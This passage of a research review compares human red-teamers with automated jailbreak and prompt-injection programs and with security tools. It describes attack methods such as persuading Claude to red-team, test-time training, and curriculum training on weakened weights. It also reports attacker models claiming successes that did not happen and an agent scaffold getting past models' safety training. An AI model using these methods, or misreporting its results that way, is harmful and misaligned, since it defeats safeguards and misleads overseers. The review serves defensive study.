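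The table shows the results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts per goal. Higher diversity scores mean more variety.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "Curiosity" method, which penalizes resemblance to earlier attacks | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
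| Trained on separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Trained on separate goals, with the style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The style reward lowered success by ten points but made the attacks considerably more varied. The drop seems to disappear if only the best of the ten attempts counts, because the attacker trained only for success and the attackers trained over several steps all reached 100%. Counting this way also hides that the attacker trained only for success sent nearly the same attack every time.

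Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity method's attacks scored as fairly diverse but looked quite uniform to a human reader. They also found that results varied a lot between training runs, and they say the field has no agreed measure of diversity.

For GPT-Red, which Xiao also worked on, OpenAI relied on the many different defenders to produce variety. Wallace and colleagues read the attacks to judge their variety, and report strong diversity even within one scenario. Since the scores were misleading in 2024, reading may be the better test, but it gives no figure that others could compare. The paper includes eight randomly chosen attacks, and at least three contain imitation reasoning. Eight attacks are too few to show whether GPT-Red depends heavily on imitation reasoning.

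### Which harms each side reaches

In Scale's study, Li and colleagues found that some kinds of harm, such as harassment and bullying, were harder for the algorithms to elicit than for people. The evidence is slight, since only 21 of the 240 behaviors involve harassment, so each one changes the rate by almost five percentage points. The red-teamer who had to switch tactics between CYGNET and LAT had used the first tactic especially for insulting messages. Such specialization might explain part of the gap, but one comment isn't enough to establish that.

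OpenAI's 2024 experiment suggests another reason why programs may cover fewer harms than their success rates imply. The jailbreak goals were varied because they came from conversations in which people had tried to get unsafe answers. But the attacker could earn part of its reward by getting any answer that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged as unsafe, whether or not it matched the goal, and that is mostly what it did. The attackers trained over several steps succeeded 79% to 86% of the time by the filter's standard but achieved the specific goal only 3% of the time. A developer who read only the first figure might think the program had tested hundreds of separate harms.

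The same researchers didn't see this problem with prompt injection, where they measured success only by the goal's own test. The attackers they trained for it succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained model, and lost little overall diversity.

### Estimating what both sides missed

The searches by GPT-Red and by Ye and colleagues found the same weakness, which raises the question of how many others remain. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the whole population they caught the first time.

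In an invented example, people find 40 weaknesses in a model, a program finds 60, and 20 are on both lists. The program found half of the people's weaknesses. If it also found half of all the weaknesses there are, its 60 imply a total of 120. In general, with n₁ and n₂ finds and m in common, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 60 / 20 = 120

Together, people and the program found 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 different weaknesses, so 40 remain unfound.

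The calculation assumes that the program was no more likely to find a weakness that people found than any other weakness. This assumption fails if some weaknesses are hard for both people and the program to find. Suppose the model has 225 weaknesses, 25 easy to find and 200 hard. People and the program each find 80% of the easy ones, but people find only 10% of the hard ones and the program finds only 20%.

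| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in the model | 25 | 200 | 225 |
| Found by people | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by the program | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Found by both | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by neither | 1 | 144 | 145 |

The totals for people, the program and both are the same as before, so the formula still gives 120 weaknesses with 40 unfound, but the true number unfound is 145. Both sides keep finding the same easy weaknesses, and the large overlap makes the search look nearly complete. The estimate would not change if the model had another 1,000 weaknesses that neither side could ever find.

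The estimate can also be too high. If people mostly find weaknesses in long conversations and the program mostly finds ways to plant instructions in documents, the overlap will be small. The estimate also depends on when two attacks count as the same weakness. If a stricter reviewer accepted only ten of the 20 matches, it would double to 240, with 150 weaknesses still unfound.

Most published comparisons lack the numbers the formula needs, because they record which targets were broken and not which weaknesses the attackers used. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison on 29 scenarios, people broke all 29 and the program broke 20. The formula gives 29 × 20 / 20 = 29, which is just the number of scenarios tested.

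## Attack programs built on human jailbreaks

The estimate of undiscovered weaknesses assumes that people and programs search separately, but many attack programs start from jailbreaks or tactics that people invented. These programs will tend to find the same weaknesses people found, which inflates the overlap between the two sets of findings.

People can supply attacks for a program to vary, write down tactics for an attacker model to follow, or persuade a model to act as a red-teamer. A program can also search for attacks first, and people can then develop what it finds.

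### Tactics from users' chats

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes an early system that took its material from ordinary chatbot users who had not been asked to attack anything. From two public collections of chat logs, the researchers picked about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the whole set for these tactics and new ones, and found about 105,000 examples, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters.

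For each attack, the system samples a few tactics and has a language model rewrite a harmful request using them. Two filters discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful.

The researchers tested the system on 159 HarmBench behaviors. Besides the usual success rate, they measured whether a program could find several different attacks on the same behavior. If A_i is the share of behaviors for which 30 tries produce i different successful attacks, the score is

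S = (1/5) · (A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4 + A_5)

A program that always finds one attack and never a second scores 20%.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B, one success | Vicuna 7B, score S | GPT-4, one success | GPT-4, score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% | 79.9% | 60.1% |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% | 78.6% | 44.9% |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

WildTeaming and PAIR are about equally good at finding one attack, but WildTeaming finds more distinct ones. Like WildTeaming, AutoDAN starts from human jailbreaks, yet it almost never finds a second attack that counts as different, so starting from them doesn't guarantee variety. WildTeaming's variety probably comes from drawing on thousands of tactics, whereas AutoDAN keeps refining a few texts.

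### A model persuaded to red-team

In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) had an experienced red-teamer talk with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until it knowingly agreed to help jailbreak other models. The red-teamer then gave it general advice on how to do so. The same conversation, unedited, also made GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro willing to attack other models, though GPT-4o was bad at it.

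The persuaded model then works alone. It plans an attack, holds a short conversation with the target, reads a judge's report and tries again, with its earlier failures still in its context. It uses its own strategies first. If these fail, it tries eight strategies written by human red-teamers, starting over with each one. In the early experiments, a person gave the model feedback between attempts. The team later replaced this feedback with fixed prompts and reports that the automated version worked just as well.

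In early runs, the attacker models often reported successes that hadn't happened, so the team added outside judges, including one whose verdicts the attackers never received.

The table gives results from the first version of the paper, on 200 HarmBench behaviors. The human figure comes from Scale AI's own summary of the work, and the Best-of-N figures come from earlier research.

| Attacker | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
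|---|---|---|
| Persuaded Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.0% | 24.0% |
| Persuaded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.0% | 14.5% |
| Both persuaded models, pooled | 98.5% | 29.5% |
| Best-of-N (repeated tries with random changes) | 88.7% | 78.0% |
| Scale's red-teamers | 98% | Not reported |

On GPT-4o, which Kritz and colleagues describe as weakly protected, the persuaded models came close to the human red-teamers. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the persuaded models did far worse than plain repetition. They had up to 90 conversations per behavior, ten with each of nine strategies, so a lack of attempts probably doesn't fully explain the result. A revised version of the paper reports that OpenAI's o3, a newer model, succeeded on 60.5% of behaviors against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

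### Plans modeled on human red-teamers

*X-Teaming* uses less human material. It is designed to imitate the way people plan an attack, so one model writes up to 50 plans for each harmful behavior. Each plan contains a persona, a context, a general approach and a course for the conversation. A second model carries out the plan, and a third scores every reply from 1 to 5. When the score drops, another model rewrites the last message.

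X-Teaming's plans are much more varied than those of ActorAttack, the strongest earlier open-source program of this kind. They average 0.702 on a diversity scale based on meaning, compared with 0.278 for ActorAttack's. The gap is smaller for the messages the programs send (0.466 and 0.288), perhaps because different personas end up asking for much the same thing.

X-Teaming succeeded on 91.8% of behaviors against a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist multi-turn attacks, compared with 21.4% for ActorAttack. The comparison covers only other programs, so it doesn't show whether X-Teaming plans as well as the people it imitates. GPT-4o was the judge, and it agreed with HarmBench's classifier on 84.5% of answers.

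X-Teaming succeeded 70.7% of the time with ten plans per behavior and 97.6% with 40. The researchers conclude that varied strategies are necessary. However, 40 plans also give the attack four times as many chances. If every behavior were equally hard and each group of ten plans had an independent 70.7% chance, at least one of four groups would succeed 99.3% of the time (1 − 0.293^4). Repetition alone could therefore explain the gain. The test was also small. The two rates match 29 and 40 successes on the 41 behaviors that HarmBench sets aside for tuning.

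### Recombining published techniques

In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) built a library of 14 families of human jailbreak techniques from the research literature, including persuasion, translation and nested fiction. A small open model, running on one consumer graphics card, combines and rewrites techniques from different families.

The program chooses families by Thompson sampling. For each family, it keeps a probability distribution over the chance of success, which is wider when the estimate is less certain. Before each attempt, it draws a random value from each distribution and picks the family with the highest draw. Families that have worked get most of the attempts, but the program still tries untested ones occasionally.

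Alotaibi and Ahmed report success on every behavior they tested against all 36 target models, with a median of 24 queries where they measured it. They caution that the same judge guides the search and determines the reported success rate, and that the search stops as soon as the judge accepts an answer, so any mistaken acceptance counts as a jailbreak. They also copied the rival methods' figures from papers that used other judges and budgets, and they don't claim that their method ranks above the others. The 36 targets include small or older models, such as GPT-5-nano and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

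### What the human part adds

A clean test would remove the human material and keep everything else the same, including the number of tries. The closest existing tests either change only part of the human material or also change something else.

Kritz and colleagues compared the strategies their attacker models invented with those that people wrote. For every attacker, adding the human strategies helped most against stronger safeguards, such as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also turned models that don't reason at length before answering into strong attackers. But the attackers tried the human strategies after their own had failed, so the gain includes the effect of up to eight more rounds of attempts. The attackers' own strategies also had human help, because the red-teamer's opening conversation and advice stayed in place throughout.

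*WildTeaming at Scale* includes a smaller test of one tactic that the system normally puts into every attack. When the researchers included it only at random, the success rate fell from 95.1% to 92.7%, a difference of one behavior out of 41. The score for finding several different attacks fell further, from 86.8% to 80.5%, and the average number of queries before a success rose from 2.46 to 3.42. The tactic mainly made successful attacks quicker to find and more varied. All the other human tactics were still available, so the test doesn't measure what the collection as a whole contributes.

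REPRO also encodes people's knowledge of defenses as rules. The program sorts each refusal into a type and looks up a ranked list of responses to that type. Alotaibi and Ahmed removed this component and found no measurable loss of success within the budget they tested. The attacker model may already have had enough knowledge to work without the rules, or the remaining techniques may have made up for their absence.

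Ye and colleagues' attack uses a language model to write forged reasoning, based on the human idea of imitating the target's own style. When they removed the imitation, the attack lost about five-sixths of its success, the largest measured loss.

Some automated attacks, such as gradient search, start without a human jailbreak, though UK AISI's automated attack on Claude used one to get past the model's own refusals.

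*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human red-teamers often miss unnatural but very effective inputs that white-box programs find. A program that only varies readable human jailbreaks will probably miss many of these inputs too.

### Which attacks count as automated

Human and automated attacks are less distinct than most comparisons suggest. *RedAgent* (2024) describes the typical automated method of its time as a language model varying an attack template that a person wrote. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, many attacker models, including those in PAIR and TAP, work from instructions with examples that people chose. At least three of the six algorithms in Scale's 2024 experiment (PAIR, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer) therefore contained people's attacks or examples.

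Entries counted as human may include automated work, since some HackAPrompt teams built software and some Crucible users wrote scripts. GPT-Red is also hard to classify, because it started from a general model that had presumably been trained on text about many jailbreaks.

The table separates what people supplied from whether anyone fitted it to the target.

| Attack | What people supplied | Did people adapt it to the target? |
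|---|---|---|
| GCG | No jailbreak | No |
| AutoDAN | Finished jailbreaks | No |
| WildTeaming | Tactics from users' chats | No |
| Persuaded models | Opening conversation, advice and eight strategies | Partly, by tuning the settings on GPT-4o |
| Scale's red-teamers | Every message | Yes, during the attack |

The last column probably matters more than the label. The jailbreaks in AutoDAN are older than the defenses in Scale's experiment, so the low scores of such algorithms partly reflect how badly old human attacks work on new defenses. The scores are weak evidence of what the same people could do by updating the program's seeds.

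### How companies divide the work

Ahmad and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that OpenAI uses manual, automated and mixed red teaming. In the mixed approach, people find a problem and a program turns it into a large test. For the image generator DALL-E 3, red-teamers with open-ended instructions found gaps that allowed misleading news-like images and sexual content, among other things. GPT-4 wrote many more prompts based on theirs. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused each prompt or rewritten it acceptably. OpenAI could easily rerun this test on later versions.

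In OpenAI's experience, people are most useful when a system can do something new and nobody has a reliable test for it. While testing GPT-4o's speech, red-teamers found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident. An attack program searching for forbidden content would not have been set up to count this as a success.

Ahmad and colleagues also note that this work takes a lot of time and money, and that reading harmful material can hurt the people who do it. As models improve, reviewers also need more specialized knowledge to tell whether an answer is dangerous. The white paper suggests that better automated methods could direct people to the most valuable areas and spare them some of the reading. The program would then search first and people would follow up, but Ahmad and colleagues don't test this arrangement.

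Microsoft's red team divides the work in a similar way. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend automation for covering more risks. The team built an open-source toolkit, PyRIT, that can produce variations on a starting prompt and score the answers. In their approach, people decide which risks matter and make the judgments that need professional knowledge, familiarity with a culture or a sense of how a distressed user might take a reply.

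Neither company reports how many weaknesses people and programs each found, so these accounts describe what experienced teams do but are not evidence that it is the best arrangement.

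## Trends in attacker strength

Attack programs have improved quickly, which affects how companies divide red-teaming between people and programs. The six algorithms in Scale AI's 2024 experiment sent single messages at default settings. By 2026, attack programs could hold conversations, test their attempts on the target and train for the task with very large amounts of computation.

Automated attackers do best where software can check whether an attack worked. In a prompt-injection test, the agent either sent the email the attacker wanted or didn't, so the program gets clear feedback and can practice as often as its budget allows. OpenAI's GPT-Red very probably did better than the typical contest entrant at prompt injection. Misuse jailbreaks, which draw out help with weapons or cyberattacks, are harder to practice because someone has to judge whether a technical answer is dangerous, and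 commercial services block many attempts before the attacker sees an answer.

### The capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models from different families and of different sizes, using attacks that imitate human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The paper derives a rule from these results that predicts the success rate on a given target from the capability gap between attacker and target.

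A success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a sharp drop around a gap of zero gives an S-shaped curve. The simplest one is

success rate = 1 / (1 + c^(−d))

Here d is the attacker's ability minus the target's, and c sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, c is 4 and a skilled person is as capable as today's target, so d is 0 and the person succeeds half the time. If each new generation of targets gains one point of ability and the person gains none, the person's success rate falls to 20%, then 5.9%, then 1.5%. An attacker model that starts equal to the target and improves as fast keeps succeeding half the time.

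One study concludes that attackers of fixed ability, such as people, may become ineffective against future models. A crowd would stay effective for longer than one person, since 100 people working independently, each with a 1.5% chance of success, would have about a 78% chance of at least one success.

The conclusion about people is extrapolated from language models that imitate them, and results with real people don't fit it well so far. In the contest data that UK AISI examined, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, people succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models are much closer in general ability. How much work a company has put into resisting attacks seems to matter more than its model's general ability, at least for now.

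Attacker models that scored higher on the social-science questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, also tended to succeed more often. The researchers therefore think developers should measure and control how well their models can persuade and manipulate. This is only a correlation, though, and models that do well in social science usually do well in other subjects too.

### More training and more search

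In OpenAI's work on GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues saved versions of the attacker and the defender at different points in one self-play run and tested them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. In another run, the success rate against one defender dipped each time the defender learned to resist the attacker's current approach, then recovered when the attacker found a new one.

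More search also helped. Revising one attack outperformed making unconnected attempts by a wider margin as the number of queries grew. GPT-Red also tested its attacks on the defender more often than the untrained GPT-5.5 did. In an exercise where it had to get a secret PIN out of a model, it learned to narrow down the possibilities by splitting them into groups.

These results mostly concern prompt injection, but GPT-Red's training also included some jailbreaks. In one or more turns, the attacker had to steer a conversation toward forbidden help, for example from debugging software to developing malware. A model graded how close the defender's reply came to the most harmful possible answer.

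OpenAI rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden content and only asked for something like a translation. It also rejected attacks that didn't look like plausible user conversations. The second rule probably kept GPT-Red from learning some of the methods people use against commercial safeguards, since Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly written by people, and 19 of them used ciphers. Wallace and colleagues don't compare GPT-Red with people on jailbreaks.

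### Attackers that learn during the attack

GPT-Red finishes its training before it attacks a new target. Red-TTT, by Hu and colleagues, keeps updating the attacker's weights during the attack, which raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4% with 120 tries per behavior. The attacker is a small open model with seven billion parameters. It makes eight attempts, updates its weights based on the results, and repeats this 15 times.

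On hard behaviors nearly every attempt fails, so instead of a yes-or-no verdict Hu and colleagues give each attempt a graded score:

r = ρ·d + 2p + 0.3e

The term p is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply fulfills the harmful request, and d measures how convincing and specific the reply is. The term e is a small reward for any engagement with the request, and ρ reduces d if the attack has drifted off topic.

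An attack needs only one success, so the average quality of the attempts doesn't matter. The method gives each attempt i out of n a weight

A_i = e^(β·r_i) / Σ e^(β·r_j) − 1/n

Positive weights make similar attempts more likely and negative weights make them less likely. With four attempts scoring 0, 1, 2 and 3 and β at 2, the weights are about −0.25, −0.23, −0.13 and +0.61, so only the best attempt is reinforced. A method that compared each score with the average would also reinforce the third. In Red-TTT, β rises during the attack, so the program becomes more selective.

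Without learning, the simplest of the three attackers would have needed about 17 times as many tries against Llama-3-8B to match its result with learning. Hu and colleagues measured this only for that pairing of attacker and model and don't claim it holds for others. Across all pairings, attackers that learned succeeded on between 23% and 69% of the behaviors on which 120 tries without learning had failed.

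The gains depended on carefully chosen settings. In the same pairing, learning raised the success rate from 49% to 66%, but changing one component at a time lowered it to between 46% and 56%. Hu and colleagues also report that the advantage persisted when a filter screened the attacker's inputs and when a different model graded the answers.

The Red-TTT results fit the capability-gap rule poorly. One target, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is far more capable than a seven-billion-parameter model, yet the learning attackers broke 63.7% of behaviors on it. The easiest target was GPT-4.1 mini, at 86.3%, although Llama-3-8B is the least capable of the four targets. General ability may predict attack skill reasonably well for models that are only instructed to attack, but less well for models that also get practice.

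### Training when every attempt fails

An attacker learns nothing from graded scores if the target refuses everything, because every reply gets the same score. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by starting with an easier target.

They first trained an adjustment to the target's weights, ΔW, that makes the model comply with almost any harmful request. They then created a series of targets with weights

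W_k = W_0 + (k/K) · ΔW

where W_0 is the original model. At k = K the model rarely refuses, and at k = 0 it is the original again. The attacker, a small model with nine billion parameters, trains against the easiest version until its average score reaches a threshold, then moves on to the next. Its score drops at each step and usually recovers.

The researchers tested this on two open models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with requests about making chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. They chose requests on which thousands of attempts by an untrained attacker had all failed, and trained a separate attacker for each. The 12 combinations of request and target included Gemma with and without extended reasoning.

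The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 cases, while two rival methods each had a clear success in only one. On gpt-oss-120b, curriculum-trained attackers succeeded in 26.4% to 61.1% of single attempts. On Gemma, their success rates ranged from under 1% to 50%, and some training runs never produced a working attack.

Results changed when one attacker trained on eight requests at once. The table shows how often a single attempt by this attacker succeeded on 39 requests it had not trained on. PRBO, a competing method, takes answers from a compliant copy of the target model and adjusts the reward for how likely the original model would have been to give them.

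| Training method | Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| PRBO | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Directly against the original model | 7.0% | 56.4% |

Direct training, which had mostly failed on single hard requests, worked well on gpt-oss-120b. Burzyński and colleagues suggest that a mixture of easy and hard requests forms a natural curriculum. The transfer to new requests is probably the more important result for developers, because one training run produced an attacker that worked on dozens of requests.

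The experiment had no human attackers, so it doesn't show whether experts would have done better. It also tested the models' own refusals, without the separate classifiers that protect commercial services. The model gpt-oss-120b, rather than a chemist, judged whether each answer counted. The rubric was strict and gave no credit for general discussion, but gpt-oss-120b graded its own answers when it was also the target.

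### Reasons for doubt

The curriculum needs the target's weights because the weakened versions are altered copies of the target. OpenAI or Anthropic could do this with their own models, but an outsider attacking Claude or ChatGPT could not. Red-TTT doesn't need the weights, but it needs replies to grade, and when a classifier blocks a request, the attacker learns only that it was blocked.

UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking shows that even this can be enough, but its search on Claude's classifiers took 660,000 queries from accounts exempt from bans. Suppose a service closes an account after 100 blocked requests and blocks half of the search's queries. Each account would last about 200 queries, so the search would need about 3,300 accounts. A person who thinks for ten minutes between attempts would lose far fewer accounts.

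Bans don't affect a developer's own tests, though. A company can let its automated attacker run without limits, show it the classifier's scores and train it on weakened copies of the model. That attacker could therefore match human experts long before an outsider's could do so against the public service. The developer would learn of weaknesses that few real attackers could find with the same methods.

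Both kinds of program also depend on a grader, and dangerous technical answers are hard to grade. In Wu and colleagues' tests, existing graders often accepted answers that contained deliberate errors, and a program trained on such a grader's judgments may learn to elicit answers that only look useful. Human red-teamers who don't know the subject, like Scale AI's in biosecurity, have the same problem. Specialists can write a rubric for a program, but it covers only the questions they thought of in advance.

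Defenders also train on the attackers' attacks. OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors in training since GPT-5.2. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks saved from GPT-Red's training on models held out of that training, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's new attacks in the contest scenarios, but did much worse on tests that OpenAI had kept out of training. An automated attacker can therefore look weaker with each generation because the target models have already been trained on its methods, while a person with an unfamiliar idea may still succeed.

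OpenAI expects this process to strengthen its automated attackers too, because a more robust defender gives the next attacker better training. OpenAI's self-play runs support this, at least for prompt injection. But an attacker trained only against one company's models may become very good at attacks the company already defends against.

### What would settle it for misuse jailbreaks

A decisive test of whether human or automated attackers are stronger would have to use a current commercial system with all its safeguards running. It would compare experts like those at UK AISI, who have taken anywhere from minutes to many hours to find a universal jailbreak, with the strongest trained attack program. Both would work on the same biological or cyber requests, with equal limits on cost and on blocked attempts. Specialists would grade the answers without knowing which side obtained them, and the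 company would not have trained the system on attacks from either side.

Afterwards, the experts would see everything the program had found and try again. If they kept finding new jailbreaks, the program would have missed something that people could find, even if its success rate was higher. Researchers would then have to repeat the test on the next few generations of models, since a single result can't show a trend. If the capability-gap rule holds for people, the experts' success rate should fall with each generation while the program's does not.

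None of the studies discussed so far includes this test. UK AISI comes closest, because it has both timed its experts and built an automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers. But it did the two on different systems and versions, and its program had no limit on blocked requests.

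## Scanners, AI agents and penetration testers in software security

Software security has come closer to testing people directly against programs. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) put ten professionals and several AI agents on the same live university network and scored what each found, in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. The field has been comparing people with older kinds of programs for longer.

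### What each kind of tester does

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private data. A web vulnerability scanner looks for such weaknesses automatically. According to *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010), the scanner visits every page it can reach on a website and lists the places that accept input, such as form fields. It then sends specially made inputs to each one and checks the responses for signs of a flaw.

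A fuzzer sends a program large amounts of invalid or partly random data and watches for crashes or leaks. Static analysis tools search a program's source code for patterns that usually indicate a problem, without running the program.

Penetration testers attack a running system the way a real intruder would. They use scanners too, but they interpret the results, check them by hand and decide what to try next. They can also combine several small weaknesses into a serious one.

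Metro (2020), in *An Empirical Case Study to Compare the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Vulnerability Detection Techniques*, uses an example to distinguish implementation bugs from design flaws. Suppose a stranger can open a private file. If the software checks permissions but the check contains a mistake, the vulnerability is an implementation bug, and changing a few lines of code fixes it. If the software never checks permissions, the vulnerability is a design flaw, and fixing it requires redesigning that part of the system.

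Scanners are better at finding bugs with a recognizable symptom. A database error after a strange input, for example, looks much the same on any website. A flaw in an application's logic often has no such symptom. If a shop lets customers claim the same refund twice, every page loads normally, and only someone who knows how refunds are supposed to work would notice a problem. According to *Research Insights Volume 9* (2016), from the security consultancy NCC Group, subtle logic bugs are hard to find automatically, and finding them depends on experience. In *Enemy of the State* (2012), Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues call ordinary scanners "point-and-shoot" tools and propose one that tracks how the application's state changes as it is used.

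Programs can also miss flaws of the kind they are built to find. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* discusses a severe memory error in libwebp, an image library used in the Chrome and Safari browsers. Fuzzers can usually find such errors given enough time. Attackers exploited this one before Google's very large fuzzing program had flagged it.

### Comparisons from 2010 to 2022

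For their 2010 study, Doupé and his co-authors built a photo-sharing website with planted flaws and ran eleven scanners on it. The scanners reliably found some types of flaw, but none of them could find certain other types.

Companies had reasons to use scanners anyway. According to the slides for *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing* (Bau, Bursztein and colleagues, 2010), some industry standards, such as the one for payment cards, require protection against common web vulnerabilities. Another question in the slides is whether automated testing is cheaper and less disruptive than the alternatives.

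Austin and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, compared four techniques on three medical records systems, extending Austin and Williams's 2011 work on the first two. Two techniques were manual. In systematic testing, a person writes test cases in advance and works through them, and in exploratory testing the person improvises. The other two were scanners and static analysis.

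No technique found every type of vulnerability, and the techniques mostly found different vulnerabilities. Static analysis found the most implementation bugs, and systematic manual testing found the most design flaws. However, 83% of the 9,140 alerts that static analysis raised on the three systems were false alarms.

Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. They used two scanners and two static analysis tools, and graduate students in a security course did the exploratory testing.

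| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | More severe ones | Found by no other technique | Found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Scanners | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The four techniques together found 1,033 different vulnerabilities, but more than one technique detected only 30 of them. Static analysis shared a single finding with the other three. Estimating the total number of flaws from the overlap between two lists of findings would suggest that very many remain undiscovered, but this method is unreliable when techniques look in such different places.

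Static analysis found the most vulnerabilities, but exploratory testers found more of the severe ones, including 119 of the 150 severe injection flaws, in which software treats a user's input as a command. The severity ratings needed human judgment. The static analysis tools rated 233 flaws of one type as high severity or worse, while a scanner rated the same underlying problem as low. Elder and colleagues decided that each of the 233 posed little risk.

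False alarms depended on the tool and its settings. Only 2% of the static analysis alerts were false this time. About 95% of one scanner's alerts were correct, compared with 9% of the other's, mostly because a single rule in the second scanner produced 2,484 false alarms.

The studies differ on which technique is most efficient. Austin and colleagues found that scanners produced the most vulnerabilities per hour, as did Metro, who tested OpenMRS in the same research group as Elder. Elder and colleagues found that scanners were the least efficient, though the gap between scanners and systematic manual testing was not statistically significant. Differences in how the studies measured effort may explain part of the disagreement. Austin and colleagues counted only the time they spent reviewing possible vulnerabilities, not setup time, while Elder and colleagues used the hours that student teams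 reported. Published rankings of jailbreak methods can also change with the unit of effort.

### Ten professionals and an AI agent on a live network

Lin and colleagues, a team from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan, ran their trial on the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each, gave everyone an ordinary student-level account and asked for at least ten hours of work over four days. Most of the ten held professional certifications, and several had found serious flaws in widely used software.

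The team also built an agent, ARTEMIS. One language model acts as a supervisor and starts other models on separate tasks, up to eight at once in the trial. A checking component tries to reproduce each suspected vulnerability before ARTEMIS submits it. One version ran on GPT-5, and the other used several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

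Six existing agents also took part. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled at an early stage. ARTEMIS used some of the same models as Claude Code and MAPTA without any refusals, so its surrounding program and instructions were enough to get past the models' safety training.

Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for informational to 8 for critical. It also earned points for technical complexity:

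TC = DC + EC if the tester exploited the flaw, and DC − 0.2 · EC if the tester only confirmed it

DC is how hard the flaw is to detect, and EC is how hard it is to exploit, each rated from 1 to 10. A tester who found an outdated server with a DC of 2 and an EC of 5 would get 7 points for breaking in but only 1 for showing that the flaw existed.

| Participant | Submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
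| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS placed second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but its rank depends on the scoring. The third professional lost points for confirming many flaws without exploiting them. If confirmed flaws earned full credit, that person would score about 153 points under the published ratings, the professional who placed first 139, and ARTEMIS 112. ARTEMIS would then be third, which is also its rank by number of valid findings. It is near the top on all of these measures, but the evidence for second place is weak.

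The scoring didn't penalize false alarms, which helped the agents. The professionals made 71 submissions, and only two were rejected, one of them as a duplicate. The better ARTEMIS version made 11 submissions, two of them invalid, and the other version made five invalid ones. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a success code. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

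The program around the model had a large effect on performance. On a large network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. The same two combinations had scored 48.6% and 45.9% on Cybench, a benchmark of short, self-contained hacking puzzles, so the Cybench results did not predict the gap on the network.

### What the agent and the professionals missed

The ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities between them, but none found more than 13, so a company that hired only one of them would have learned of about a quarter at best. Most of the professionals found the same two, but usually only one or two people found each of the others.

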